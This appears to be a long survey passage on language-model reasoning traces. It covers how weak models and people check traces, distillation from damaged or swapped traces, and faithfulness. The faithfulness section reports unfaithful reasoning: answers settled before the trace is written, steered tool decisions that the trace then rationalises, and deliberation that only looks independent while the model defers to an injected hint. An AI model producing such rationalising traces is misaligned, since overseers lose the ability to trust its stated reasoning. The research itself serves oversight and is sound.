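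How well transfer utility predicts F1 on MATH also depends on the checker. Transfer utility correlated positively with precision for all three checkers and both kinds of error, from 0.53 to 0.90. But its correlation with F1 was only 0.14 for OLMo-3-7B on natural errors, and −0.61 for Llama-3.2-1B on inserted ones. Roytburg and colleagues nevertheless write that transfer utility strongly predicts F1 through precision in all of these cases.

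Llama's recall on inserted MATH errors fell as the traces' transfer utility rose, with a correlation of −0.75. It caught 53% of the errors in traces from Magistral, which had the lowest transfer utility, but 26% of those in Kimi-K2's and 18% of those in DeepSeek-R1's. Llama could hardly tell correct reasoning from incorrect in any of these traces, and it seems to have accepted the long, thorough ones more readily. Traces that are better to work from may also be more convincing to a checker this weak.

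### Whether seeing the reasoning helps a model judge

Roytburg and colleagues always showed their checkers the trace, so they could not measure whether it was better than no trace. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) made that comparison in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked ten models to judge answers, first with only the question and answer, and then with the reasoning as well. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical.

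Qwen3-8B answered 23% of one set of factual questions correctly. When the same model judged those answers without the reasoning, it accepted about half of the wrong ones, and with the reasoning it accepted 86% of them. All seven judges that Tu and colleagues classed as weak were less accurate on both factual datasets when they were given the reasoning.

Stronger judges sometimes benefited. On the same questions, the share of wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fell from 29% to 8%, and its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. Some of that drop came from Claude being stricter in general, because the share of correct answers it rejected also rose from 9% to 44%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not change. On the other factual dataset, Claude's accuracy fell from 85% to 78%.

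On grade-school mathematics, seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B much worse at catching mistakes, even though its overall accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87%. Overall accuracy rose because 94% of the answers were correct and the model now accepted 99% of them.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to how a trace reads. They interrupted coherent reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false facts had a larger effect. So judges respond to factual errors, but they also penalise sound reasoning that flows badly. Presumably they also give some credit to faulty reasoning when it reads smoothly.

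### A comparison of six formats with human readers

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of how the layout of reasoning affects people. The researchers recruited 50 people through courses at Oregon State University and had GPT-5 present its solutions in six formats. The 27 problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and made 42 faulty versions by inserting one error in each.

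Each participant worked on three problems and saw each one in all six formats, in random order. One problem tested whether they understood the structure of the reasoning, one tested whether they could find errors, and one measured how far they would trust the reasoning.

| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct versions | Would rely on it (1–5) | Chose it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
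| Direct answer | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Step by step | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 11 |
| Template from similar problems | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 7 |

The other five participants saw no difference in helpfulness.

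Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check better with plain step-by-step reasoning, though the evidence for this is uneven. Participants noticed that something was wrong, or at least said they could not tell, in 92% to 96% of faulty versions whatever the format, and step-by-step reasoning had the lowest rate by a small margin. It did better when participants had to find the faulty step, which they did in 21 of 22 cases, compared with 12 of 21 for the plan format. That gap is unlikely to be chance (an exact test gives p of about 0.004, if the judgements are independent). But the series of smaller questions, which is also a structured format, did almost as well as step-by-step reasoning.

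The claim about false alarms is weaker. Lim and colleagues stress that the rate was 2.7 times as high for the series of smaller questions as for step-by-step reasoning, but the counts were only five false alarms and two. The same test gives p of about 0.24 for this difference. A vote of 13 to 11 out of 50 also does not establish that people prefer plans.

The design may also have made errors easier to find. Participants saw the same problem six times, with errors in some versions and not in others, so they could compare the versions or remember the right answer. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the formats but does not remove it. Outside the study, a user usually has only one trace and can't make such comparisons.

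People who found the faulty step often failed to identify what was wrong with it. None of the 12 people who located the error in the plan format chose the right description of it from the list, and even in the best format only 11 of 19 did. People also often disagreed about which step was most important. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 for templates to 0.37 for the majority vote, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

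Lim and colleagues inserted errors only for the error-finding task, so the trust ratings cover only correct solutions and cannot show over-reliance. A reliance score of 4.04 for a correct solution is arguably good calibration. Testing whether a format makes people too trusting would also require ratings for wrong solutions.

These solutions were also much shorter than the traces in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment. They averaged fewer than four steps, and GPT-5 wrote them for display, so they are closer to the summaries that users of closed models see than to a raw trace of several thousand tokens. Finding errors in a trace that long is a different task, and plain step-by-step text may not keep its advantage there.

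### Missing steps and misplaced trust

In a larger study, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one image and one short scenario, with a model's moral judgement and its explanation. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

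They flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound explanations. Omissions are hard to notice because there is no faulty sentence to find. Park and colleagues add that readers may think a missing step was too obvious to mention. A reader who half-remembers Fermat's theorem may assume the same about the steps missing from "Fermat, so 1".

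People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as people who had seen a sound explanation (3.2). People who noticed the error rated their trust at 2.0. Noticing it may not have caused the lower trust, because people who already distrusted the system or disagreed with its verdict may have looked harder for mistakes.

Confident wording reduced the share of explanations that people flagged from 47% to 41%, compared with neutral wording, but didn't change their reported trust. Those averages appear to include sound explanations, so part of the drop may be because people became less willing to flag anything. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions, which people already missed most often.

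Other studies disagree about whether explanations help overall. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust a party, with and without a model's explanation. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If most explanations are right, people can do better on average by believing them, even if they seriously over-rely on them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined how people use explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a model's answers. Lim and colleagues cite it for the finding that explanations can increase reliance on incorrect output.

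People can also over-rely on a record of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the work of an AI agent that operated a computer. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which was one of the task's requirements. Others accepted wrong results because the process looked reasonable or because they could see the kind of information they would have used themselves. In a hiring experiment, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing people the AI's reasoning led them to make less use of knowledge that the AI lacked.

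### Comparing people with models

Park and colleagues gave the same material and error-finding task to six models that can process images. Omissions were the hardest errors for the models to find, as they were for people. The models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of inventions.

Models' performance on omissions also depended heavily on the instructions. Models caught 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors, and 79% when the prompt described the types of error to look for. The false-alarm rate on sound explanations was 20% with both prompts. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. Roytburg and colleagues' checkers got only a general instruction, so they might do better with a more specific one. Nobody has tested whether similar instructions would help people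 as much.

Weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they could see fluent reasoning, and people flagged fewer explanations when the wording was confident. Both results suggest that a trace can persuade a reader who cannot properly check it, but this similarity is looser than the first because the studies used different tasks and changed different features of the text.

No study has yet tested whether weak models and people can find mistakes in the same long, raw traces, which is the case that matters most here. Roytburg and colleagues tested no people and list this as a limitation. Lim and colleagues tested no models on their 42 faulty solutions. Park and colleagues tested both, but on short explanations of moral judgements, where correctness is itself disputed. Kirchner and colleagues had people check finished solutions under a time limit. Bhambri and colleagues asked people to rate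 how well they could follow a trace, but did not test whether they could find its mistakes.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has a design that researchers could adapt. Its participants judged eight science and mathematics answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw the full trace, some a summary, and some only the solution. Giving the same items to Phi-3-Mini and to a stronger model would show whether each kind of reader gains from the trace. If the traces came from several models, the experiment would also show whether transfer utility, which takes little effort to measure, predicts how well people can check a trace.

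## Whether models learn from traces when trained on them

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, the student, on thousands of traces from another model, the teacher, so that the student can later solve new problems alone. By contrast, a weaker model that continues from a trace uses it for only one problem. A trace that is good for one of these uses may not be good for the other. Students have even learned from traces that contain errors or were written for a different problem.

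### How distillation works

The developer has the teacher solve a set of problems and usually keeps only the traces that reach the right answer. Each training example consists of a problem, a trace and an answer. At every position in the trace and answer, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote. Write x for the problem and y₁, y₂, … for the teacher's tokens. Training reduces the loss

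L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where π is the student's probability for each of the teacher's tokens. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the trace is right. The thorough trace of the remainder problem gives the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and training on it makes the 3 more likely after "2, 4". If the trace wrongly had a 1 there, training would make the 1 more likely in the same way. Ordinary words also count the same as digits in the formula, so a student can reduce its loss a good deal by learning the teacher's phrasing.

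A trace in a model's prompt affects only the current response and doesn't change the model's parameters. A student model trained on a teacher's traces doesn't have the teacher's text when it gets a new problem, so it must write its own trace. An early mistake can leave it continuing from text unlike anything in its training examples.

A prompt can also include worked examples from other problems, which is closer to training, but models sometimes copy these too literally. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a worked example about forming two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 with the smallest possible difference. The new problem was about the same digits and divisibility by 22. The model reused the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, and ignored the requirement that the last digit be even. The model was partly right, apparently by luck, because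 each set of alternate digits must sum to 18 if the new number uses each digit once. A student model that trains on thousands of different problems should be less likely to copy any one of them, though it can still copy their style.

### Small students and long traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strongest teacher with the most detailed traces produces the best student. They trained ten students on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 in competition mathematics. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long traces with reflection and changes of approach, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote short ones. The researchers kept only the problems that both had solved. In a separate comparison, they used a larger and a smaller model from the same family as teachers, and did this for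 three families.

The first two columns of numbers give each student's mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The other three show how many points the student gained or lost by learning from the larger teacher instead of the smaller one.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Qwen teachers (72B or 3B) | Gemma teachers (27B or 9B) | Llama teachers (70B or 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −3.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
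| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | +1.6 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +6.6 | +1.4 | +6.8 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +6.5 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +4.3 | +3.4 | +6.7 |

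All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Only the two smallest students did worse with the larger teacher in all three teacher families, and for the 1.5B and 3B students, the better teacher size depended on the family. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by about 0.7 points, and several of the gaps are no bigger than that.

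Qwen 32B had the largest gain, 13.7 points, partly because it wrote the short traces itself and so had little to learn from them. These are comparisons between two kinds of training, so a student that scored lower with long traces was not necessarily worse than before it was trained.

Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models learn best from text close to what they would write anyway. In support of this, a 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size, and students without prior instruction training had larger gaps, so size is not the only limit. Long traces also seem to make some small students write too much. In one example, a student trained on long traces repeated its thoughts without stopping. Qwen 3B wrote an average of 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, compared with 576 after training on short ones.

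Training on a mix of long and short traces worked better than training on either alone. With one part long traces to four parts short, Qwen 3B reached 45.9%, compared with 40.3% for long traces alone and 43.4% for short ones. Its responses averaged 1,249 tokens and still included some changes of approach. Li, Yue and colleagues found this ratio best for Qwen 3B on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, so the gain is probably a little overstated. But Llama 3B also improved with the mix, reaching 35.1%, compared with 32.5% for long traces alone and 33.1% for short ones. Mixing traces from a larger and a smaller teacher in the same ratio helped both models by similar amounts.

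If familiarity matters most, a developer could select traces by the probability the student assigns them before training. The natural score is the average log-probability per token, since the total would favour short traces regardless of content. But taking only the highest-scoring traces could backfire, because a student has little to learn from text it already predicts well. A mixture with a minority of unfamiliar traces has succeeded, which suggests that the best material may lie somewhere between the most and least familiar traces.

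### Damaged traces in mathematics

A student model might learn from the facts and calculations in a trace, or from the way one step leads to another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by damaging traces in different ways. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a basic set of 4,618 mathematical traces from QwQ-32B-Preview that led to correct answers. To test structure, they used another model to divide the traces into steps at each change of direction or self-check. They then shuffled steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the written solution after each trace intact.

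| Training traces | Mean accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Traces that led to wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
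| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced from other problems | 52.0% |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps matters little. The evidence supports the first claim well. Shuffling all the steps removed the benefit of training, and replacing them all left the student 12 points worse than before training. Length cannot explain that drop, because the altered traces were about as long as the originals.

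The claim about content is too strong. When the researchers replaced every digit, accuracy fell far below the untrained student's. Arithmetic helps explain why replacing 70% of the digits did so little harm and replacing all of them did so much. If 70% of digits become random, about 30% stay as they were and another 7% match the right digit by chance. The right digit therefore appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%, so a student that writes the most probable digit will often still be right. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the student can learn only to write digits at random. The experiment shows that a student can learn correct content from noisy examples, as long as enough of that content remains.

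Traces that end in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound steps, with one error that spoils the result. A difference of three or four points may also be due to chance. Removing 20% of the sentences with words like "wait" gave a lower score (62.3%) than removing 50% of them (65.9%), which is hard to explain as an effect of the removal.

Li, Cao and colleagues also trained this student on short, clean worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public dataset, and its accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it dropped from 84.8% to 70.4%. Li, Yue and colleagues trained the same student on short solutions that it had written itself, and it scored 82.3% on a similar test, so shortness alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The unfamiliar source of the NuminaMath solutions may have mattered more, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

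A student trained on damaged traces also imitates the damage, which makes its own traces harder to read whatever its accuracy. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, it would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

### Irrelevant traces in mazes

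Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further and paired each problem with the trace of a different problem. Natural-language reasoning is hard to verify step by step, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the number of steps needed to reach it to the estimated distance from there to the goal, and it always explores the cell with the lowest total next. Each line of the trace records a cell that A* adds to its list or finishes exploring, along with the cell's two numbers. The plan, which is the sequence of moves through the maze, follows the trace.

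The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only plans, some saw each maze with its own trace, and some saw each maze with its correct plan but the trace of another, randomly chosen maze. The training mazes came from either Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, or the Searchformer method, which places walls at random and leaves loops and open spaces. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid path.

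| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, own traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, own traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

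Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, and drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves. Models trained on Wilson mazes did about as well with swapped traces as with the right ones, and models trained on Searchformer mazes did much better with swapped traces. The models trained with swapped traces also learned to write traces, but none were valid for the maze they were solving.

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze being solved, so the jump from 10% to 83% must have another cause. Writing a long trace may give the model more computation before it produces a plan. Alternatively, predicting A* traces may teach it how coordinates and neighbouring cells work, which it needs to know for any maze. Training a model with equally long meaningless filler in place of the trace would help distinguish these explanations, because filler would provide the extra computation without teaching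 the model about coordinates and cells.

It is harder to explain why training on irrelevant traces should work better than training on relevant ones. Errors in a trace will hurt a model that relies on it but not one that has learned to ignore it. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that models trained on relevant traces often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit, without producing a valid solution. If models trained on irrelevant traces stop more reliably, that could account for part of their advantage.

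When right and swapped traces were mixed in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy. As the share grew, accuracy recovered until it matched or passed that of the model trained only on right traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, takes this to suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. The result also fits the idea of reliance, since a model can learn to use its trace or to ignore it, but training on a mixture doesn't consistently reward either.

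Even models trained only on correct traces did not always produce valid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on problems whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new problems of the same length, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of those solutions had a valid trace. At 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those solutions had a valid trace. This standard is strict, since one illegal step makes the whole trace invalid, and longer traces leave more room for error. Still, the model often reached a correct solution that its trace did not support.

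### Whether mazes and mathematics agree

Both studies show that students can learn from traces with mistakes in them. Their results differ on whether a trace has to be about the problem. When Li, Cao and colleagues replaced every step with material from other problems, the closest they came to swapping traces, their student scored 22 points lower than with intact traces. In the mazes, swapping traces either barely lowered performance or improved it.

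The two changes differ in whether they preserve the trace's internal order. A swapped A* trace is still a complete, orderly search, but of a different maze. A mathematical trace with every step replaced combines steps from many problems, so it lacks internal order as well as relevance. Perhaps student models need traces to be orderly but not relevant. Giving each mathematics problem one whole trace from a different problem would test this, but neither study did so.

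The students also had different starting points. The maze models had no prior training and improved with almost any practice on grids. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve more than half of the mathematics problems, so bad examples could damage its existing skills. However, prior training is probably not the whole explanation, since Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which had ordinary language training. The tasks also differ. Every maze requires the same procedure, much of which a network may be able to carry out internally. Competition mathematics requires many different methods, and a student that writes irrelevant algebra has probably lost the text in which it would have worked out the answer.

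The maze results are therefore good evidence that a gain from training on traces does not prove that the student learned the reasoning in them. They give little reason to think that relevance is unimportant in mathematics, where the only direct test suggests that it matters.

### What people thought of the best training material

The traces in these experiments were deliberately wrong or irrelevant. Bhambri and colleagues asked whether traces that people find clear also help student models most. They used CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. Each question comes with a passage of facts, and answering it usually takes one or two of those facts. They used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing.

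DeepSeek-R1 generated the first set of traces, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. GPT-4o-mini turned each of these traces into a summary of under 100 words for the second set and, separately, into an explanation of the answer for the third. The fourth set consisted of the correct facts that an algorithm extracted from the passage. The student models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

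Every student except Qwen3-8B learned best from R1's traces, and Llama-3.2-1B gained the most from them. Summaries and explanations worked better than the algorithm's extracts, which ranked last, along with a set of deliberately incorrect traces from the group's earlier work.

Each group of raters saw the same five questions with only one type of trace. They rated the traces' clarity on the five-point scale and reported how demanding and frustrating the task was.

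| Trace | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original | 3.46 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Algorithm's extract | 4.84 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The differences in ratings between R1's traces and the algorithm's were statistically significant on every measure of interpretability and on mental demand, effort and frustration.

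People and small models need different things from a trace, which may explain why the clearest traces were such poor training material. Suppose an extract states that one person held a post from 2001 to 2005 and another from 2003 to 2007. A person can see that the two overlapped, and extra explanation only gets in the way. A small model may learn to compare the dates only from text that spells out the comparison, which the extract doesn't do. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* reports an error analysis that is consistent with this explanation. After training on correct traces, Llama-3.2-1B wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer in up to 51.8% of samples from the CoTemp dataset, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in 42.8%. The figures for both models were above 93% on the MARCO dataset but only about 5% on bAbI. On CoTemp and MARCO, the models had often learned to produce the right facts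 without learning to use them to reach the answer.

The main weakness of the comparison is that R1's traces differ from the others in length and detail as well as in clarity. Bhambri and colleagues did not vary these separately, so their results do not show that unclear writing helps a student model. A fairer test would be to rewrite R1's traces in clear prose, keeping every step, and train a separate student on each version. If the clear version worked just as well, developers could use readable training material without losing accuracy.

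The conclusion that the most useful traces don't need meaningful structure goes beyond this evidence. R1's traces were tiring to read, but they scored above the middle of the scale on every published rating of interpretability. The raters also saw only five examples out of thousands, and the questions were simple compared with competition mathematics.

Bhambri and colleagues found that R1's detailed traces helped Llama-3.2-1B most on questions about time, but Li, Yue and colleagues found that QwQ's long traces were worse for the same model than short ones in mathematics. The amount of text may explain these opposite results, since Bhambri and colleagues limited training sequences to 1,024 tokens, whereas Li, Yue and colleagues allowed up to 16,384. A 1B model may benefit from a few extra steps but struggle to learn from several thousand tokens of them.

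### From reading a trace to training on it

Roytburg and colleagues give distillation as one reason to care about transfer utility, but they did not train any student models on the traces they scored. Their results therefore do not show whether a trace that helps a weak model when placed in its prompt will also help as training data.

Traces that help a model when placed in its prompt may not help when it is trained on them. Transfer utility rises with the length of a source model's traces, with a correlation of 0.68. But Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two weak models used to measure it, did worse when Li, Yue and colleagues trained it on long mathematical traces than on short ones. Long traces written by another model may give it useful results to draw on, but be too difficult for it to write itself. Traces can also be useful for training but not in a prompt. Swapped traces made good training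 material in the maze experiments, although a model that trusted one in its prompt would get no help with the maze.

Results in mathematics allow a loose check of whether transfer utility predicts how much students learn from individual teachers. Roytburg and colleagues ranked QwQ-32B fourth of 12 models for transfer utility and a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tenth. Li, Yue and colleagues used an earlier version of QwQ and a 32B R1 model as teachers. Qwen 3B scored 40.3% after learning from QwQ and 33.5% after learning from the R1 model, as transfer utility would predict. But Llama 3B scored slightly higher after learning from the R1 model (33.3%) than from QwQ (32.5%). Two students and two teachers are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the two studies used different versions of QwQ.

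Roytburg and colleagues have published their traces, and all 12 source models solved the same 1,761 problems. The traces could therefore be split into 12 training sets, each covering the same problems but written by a different model. Researchers could train several student models on each set, test them on new problems, and check whether transfer utility predicts the results better than trace length or the probability the student assigns to the trace. They would need students both below and above about 3 billion parameters, since the traces that work best for one group may work poorly for the other.

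## Whether a readable trace shows how the answer was reached

A clear trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show what determined the answer. If the remainder problem was in a model's training data, the model could recall the answer and then write the same thorough trace.

Faithfulness also differs from validity. A trace is valid if every step is correct and the steps together derive the answer from the problem. If the model recalled the answer, its thorough trace is valid but unfaithful. If the model instead used the cycle but wrote that 100 is 4 × 24, it would still pick the last remainder and correctly answer 1. That trace would be faithful but invalid.

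A student learning to find such remainders needs a valid trace, whether or not the model recalled the answer. Someone deciding whether to give the same model 7^1003 needs a faithful trace, because recalling one answer is no evidence that the model can use the method. A reader who trusts a step because the answer is right assumes that a wrong step would have led to a wrong answer.

### Answers settled before the trace ends

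Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the prompt or the trace and checking whether the answer changes, by removing relevant knowledge from the model's parameters, or by examining its internal activity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that covers all three approaches, warns that methods for improving faithfulness target particular proxies for it, so a gain on one measure may not carry over to another.

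In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from a model's internal activity. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probe could predict the answer long before another model reading the trace could. Using the probe to stop the trace early cut up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, so much of the text made little difference to the answer. On hard science questions, the reduction was at most 30%. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests that they are more than a stylistic habit.

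Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models decide whether to call an external tool in *Therefore I am. I Think*. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any of its trace. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it towards the opposite decision, 7% to 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The trace often then justified the new decision.

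It is unclear whether traces become less faithful as models grow. Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they may, but *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on their written steps, regardless of their later training.

### How much a step matters

Du and colleagues worked at the level of single steps. They defined a step's importance as the change in expected reward that it brings about:

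A(s, a) = V(s + a) − V(s)

Here s is the problem and the trace so far, a is the next step, and V is the expected reward if the model continues from that point. The reward is 1 if the continuation ends in the same answer as the original trace and 0 otherwise, so V is the probability that the model reaches that answer. A is called the advantage in reinforcement learning.

To estimate V, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached the original answer. Suppose 30 of 50 continuations from the remainder problem alone end with the answer 1, and 48 of 50 do once the trace includes the cycle. The sentence that gives the cycle then has an advantage of 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36.

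With only 50 continuations per point, many small changes are noise. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts in the probability and pooled the estimates on either side of each. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the probability by more than 0.1. When they repeated the selection with half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the chosen steps passed the same test on the other half.

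In one geometry trace, two similar-looking sentences introduce checks for a mistake. The first check, of the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, of a point's coordinates, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

With thinking mode off, only 1.8% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems were consequential. The right answer was the more likely outcome throughout 25% of the 1.7B model's responses and 39% of the 8B model's. Turning on thinking mode raised the 1.7B model's share from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that larger models and thinking models improve mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

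That doesn't follow, because each continuation includes the rest of the reasoning. Someone who is good at long division is already likely to get the right answer when they write the first line, but they still need to do the working. Du and colleagues also note that a step can be logically necessary and have no advantage, because the model would reliably have reached the answer anyway. To show that the answer was already settled, they would have needed to make the model answer immediately. They also left out thinking-mode responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. Those probably came mostly from harder problems, so the 61% may be too high.

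Their experiment with hints is better evidence. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which online commenters had clearly judged the writer to be in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the writer in 37% of cases, and 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When told that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the model sided with the writer in 95% of cases, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step.

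In one of these traces, the model weighs intentions and hurt feelings for several paragraphs and mentions the expert near the end. The trace would pass a common test of faithfulness because it acknowledges the hint. But before the model wrote the first line, it was already almost certain to agree with the expert, so neither the deliberation nor the acknowledgement affected the verdict.

### Whether the text reveals the important steps

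Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps, using four Qwen models as judges. They gave each judge the problem, the reference answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to estimate that step's advantage. They scored how well each judge ranked consequential steps above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores about 0.02, roughly the share of steps that are consequential.

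Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. Predicting labels based on half of the continuations from the other half scored about 0.6, which gives a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the main test set.

The researchers also trained the same four models as critics to predict the probability at each point. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with incorrect answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct ones. In incorrect responses, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in correct responses.

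Du and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. Mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a right answer, or the critics may have learned a shortcut, since the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one where the model states its final answer.

Another of their results supports the shortcut explanation. When they measured each step's effect on the probability of a correct answer instead of the original answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to random guessing. If a model fails to solve a problem and makes up an answer in its last line, that line makes one particular wrong answer far more likely but hardly changes the probability of a correct one, which was already low. Rescoring the critics without the lines that state the final answer would show how much of the gap the shortcut explains.

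The low scores mean that a reader cannot reliably tell which lines mattered, at least for these small models and mathematics problems. The critics also stayed far below the noise ceiling on the longer traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in thinking mode. The scores do not mean that the text misdescribes the reasoning, because a step's advantage depends on what the source model would otherwise have done, and the trace contains little information about that. Someone who understood every line of the geometry trace would still not know that, before the second check, the model had a 52% chance of reaching its answer.

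### Right answers with wrong steps

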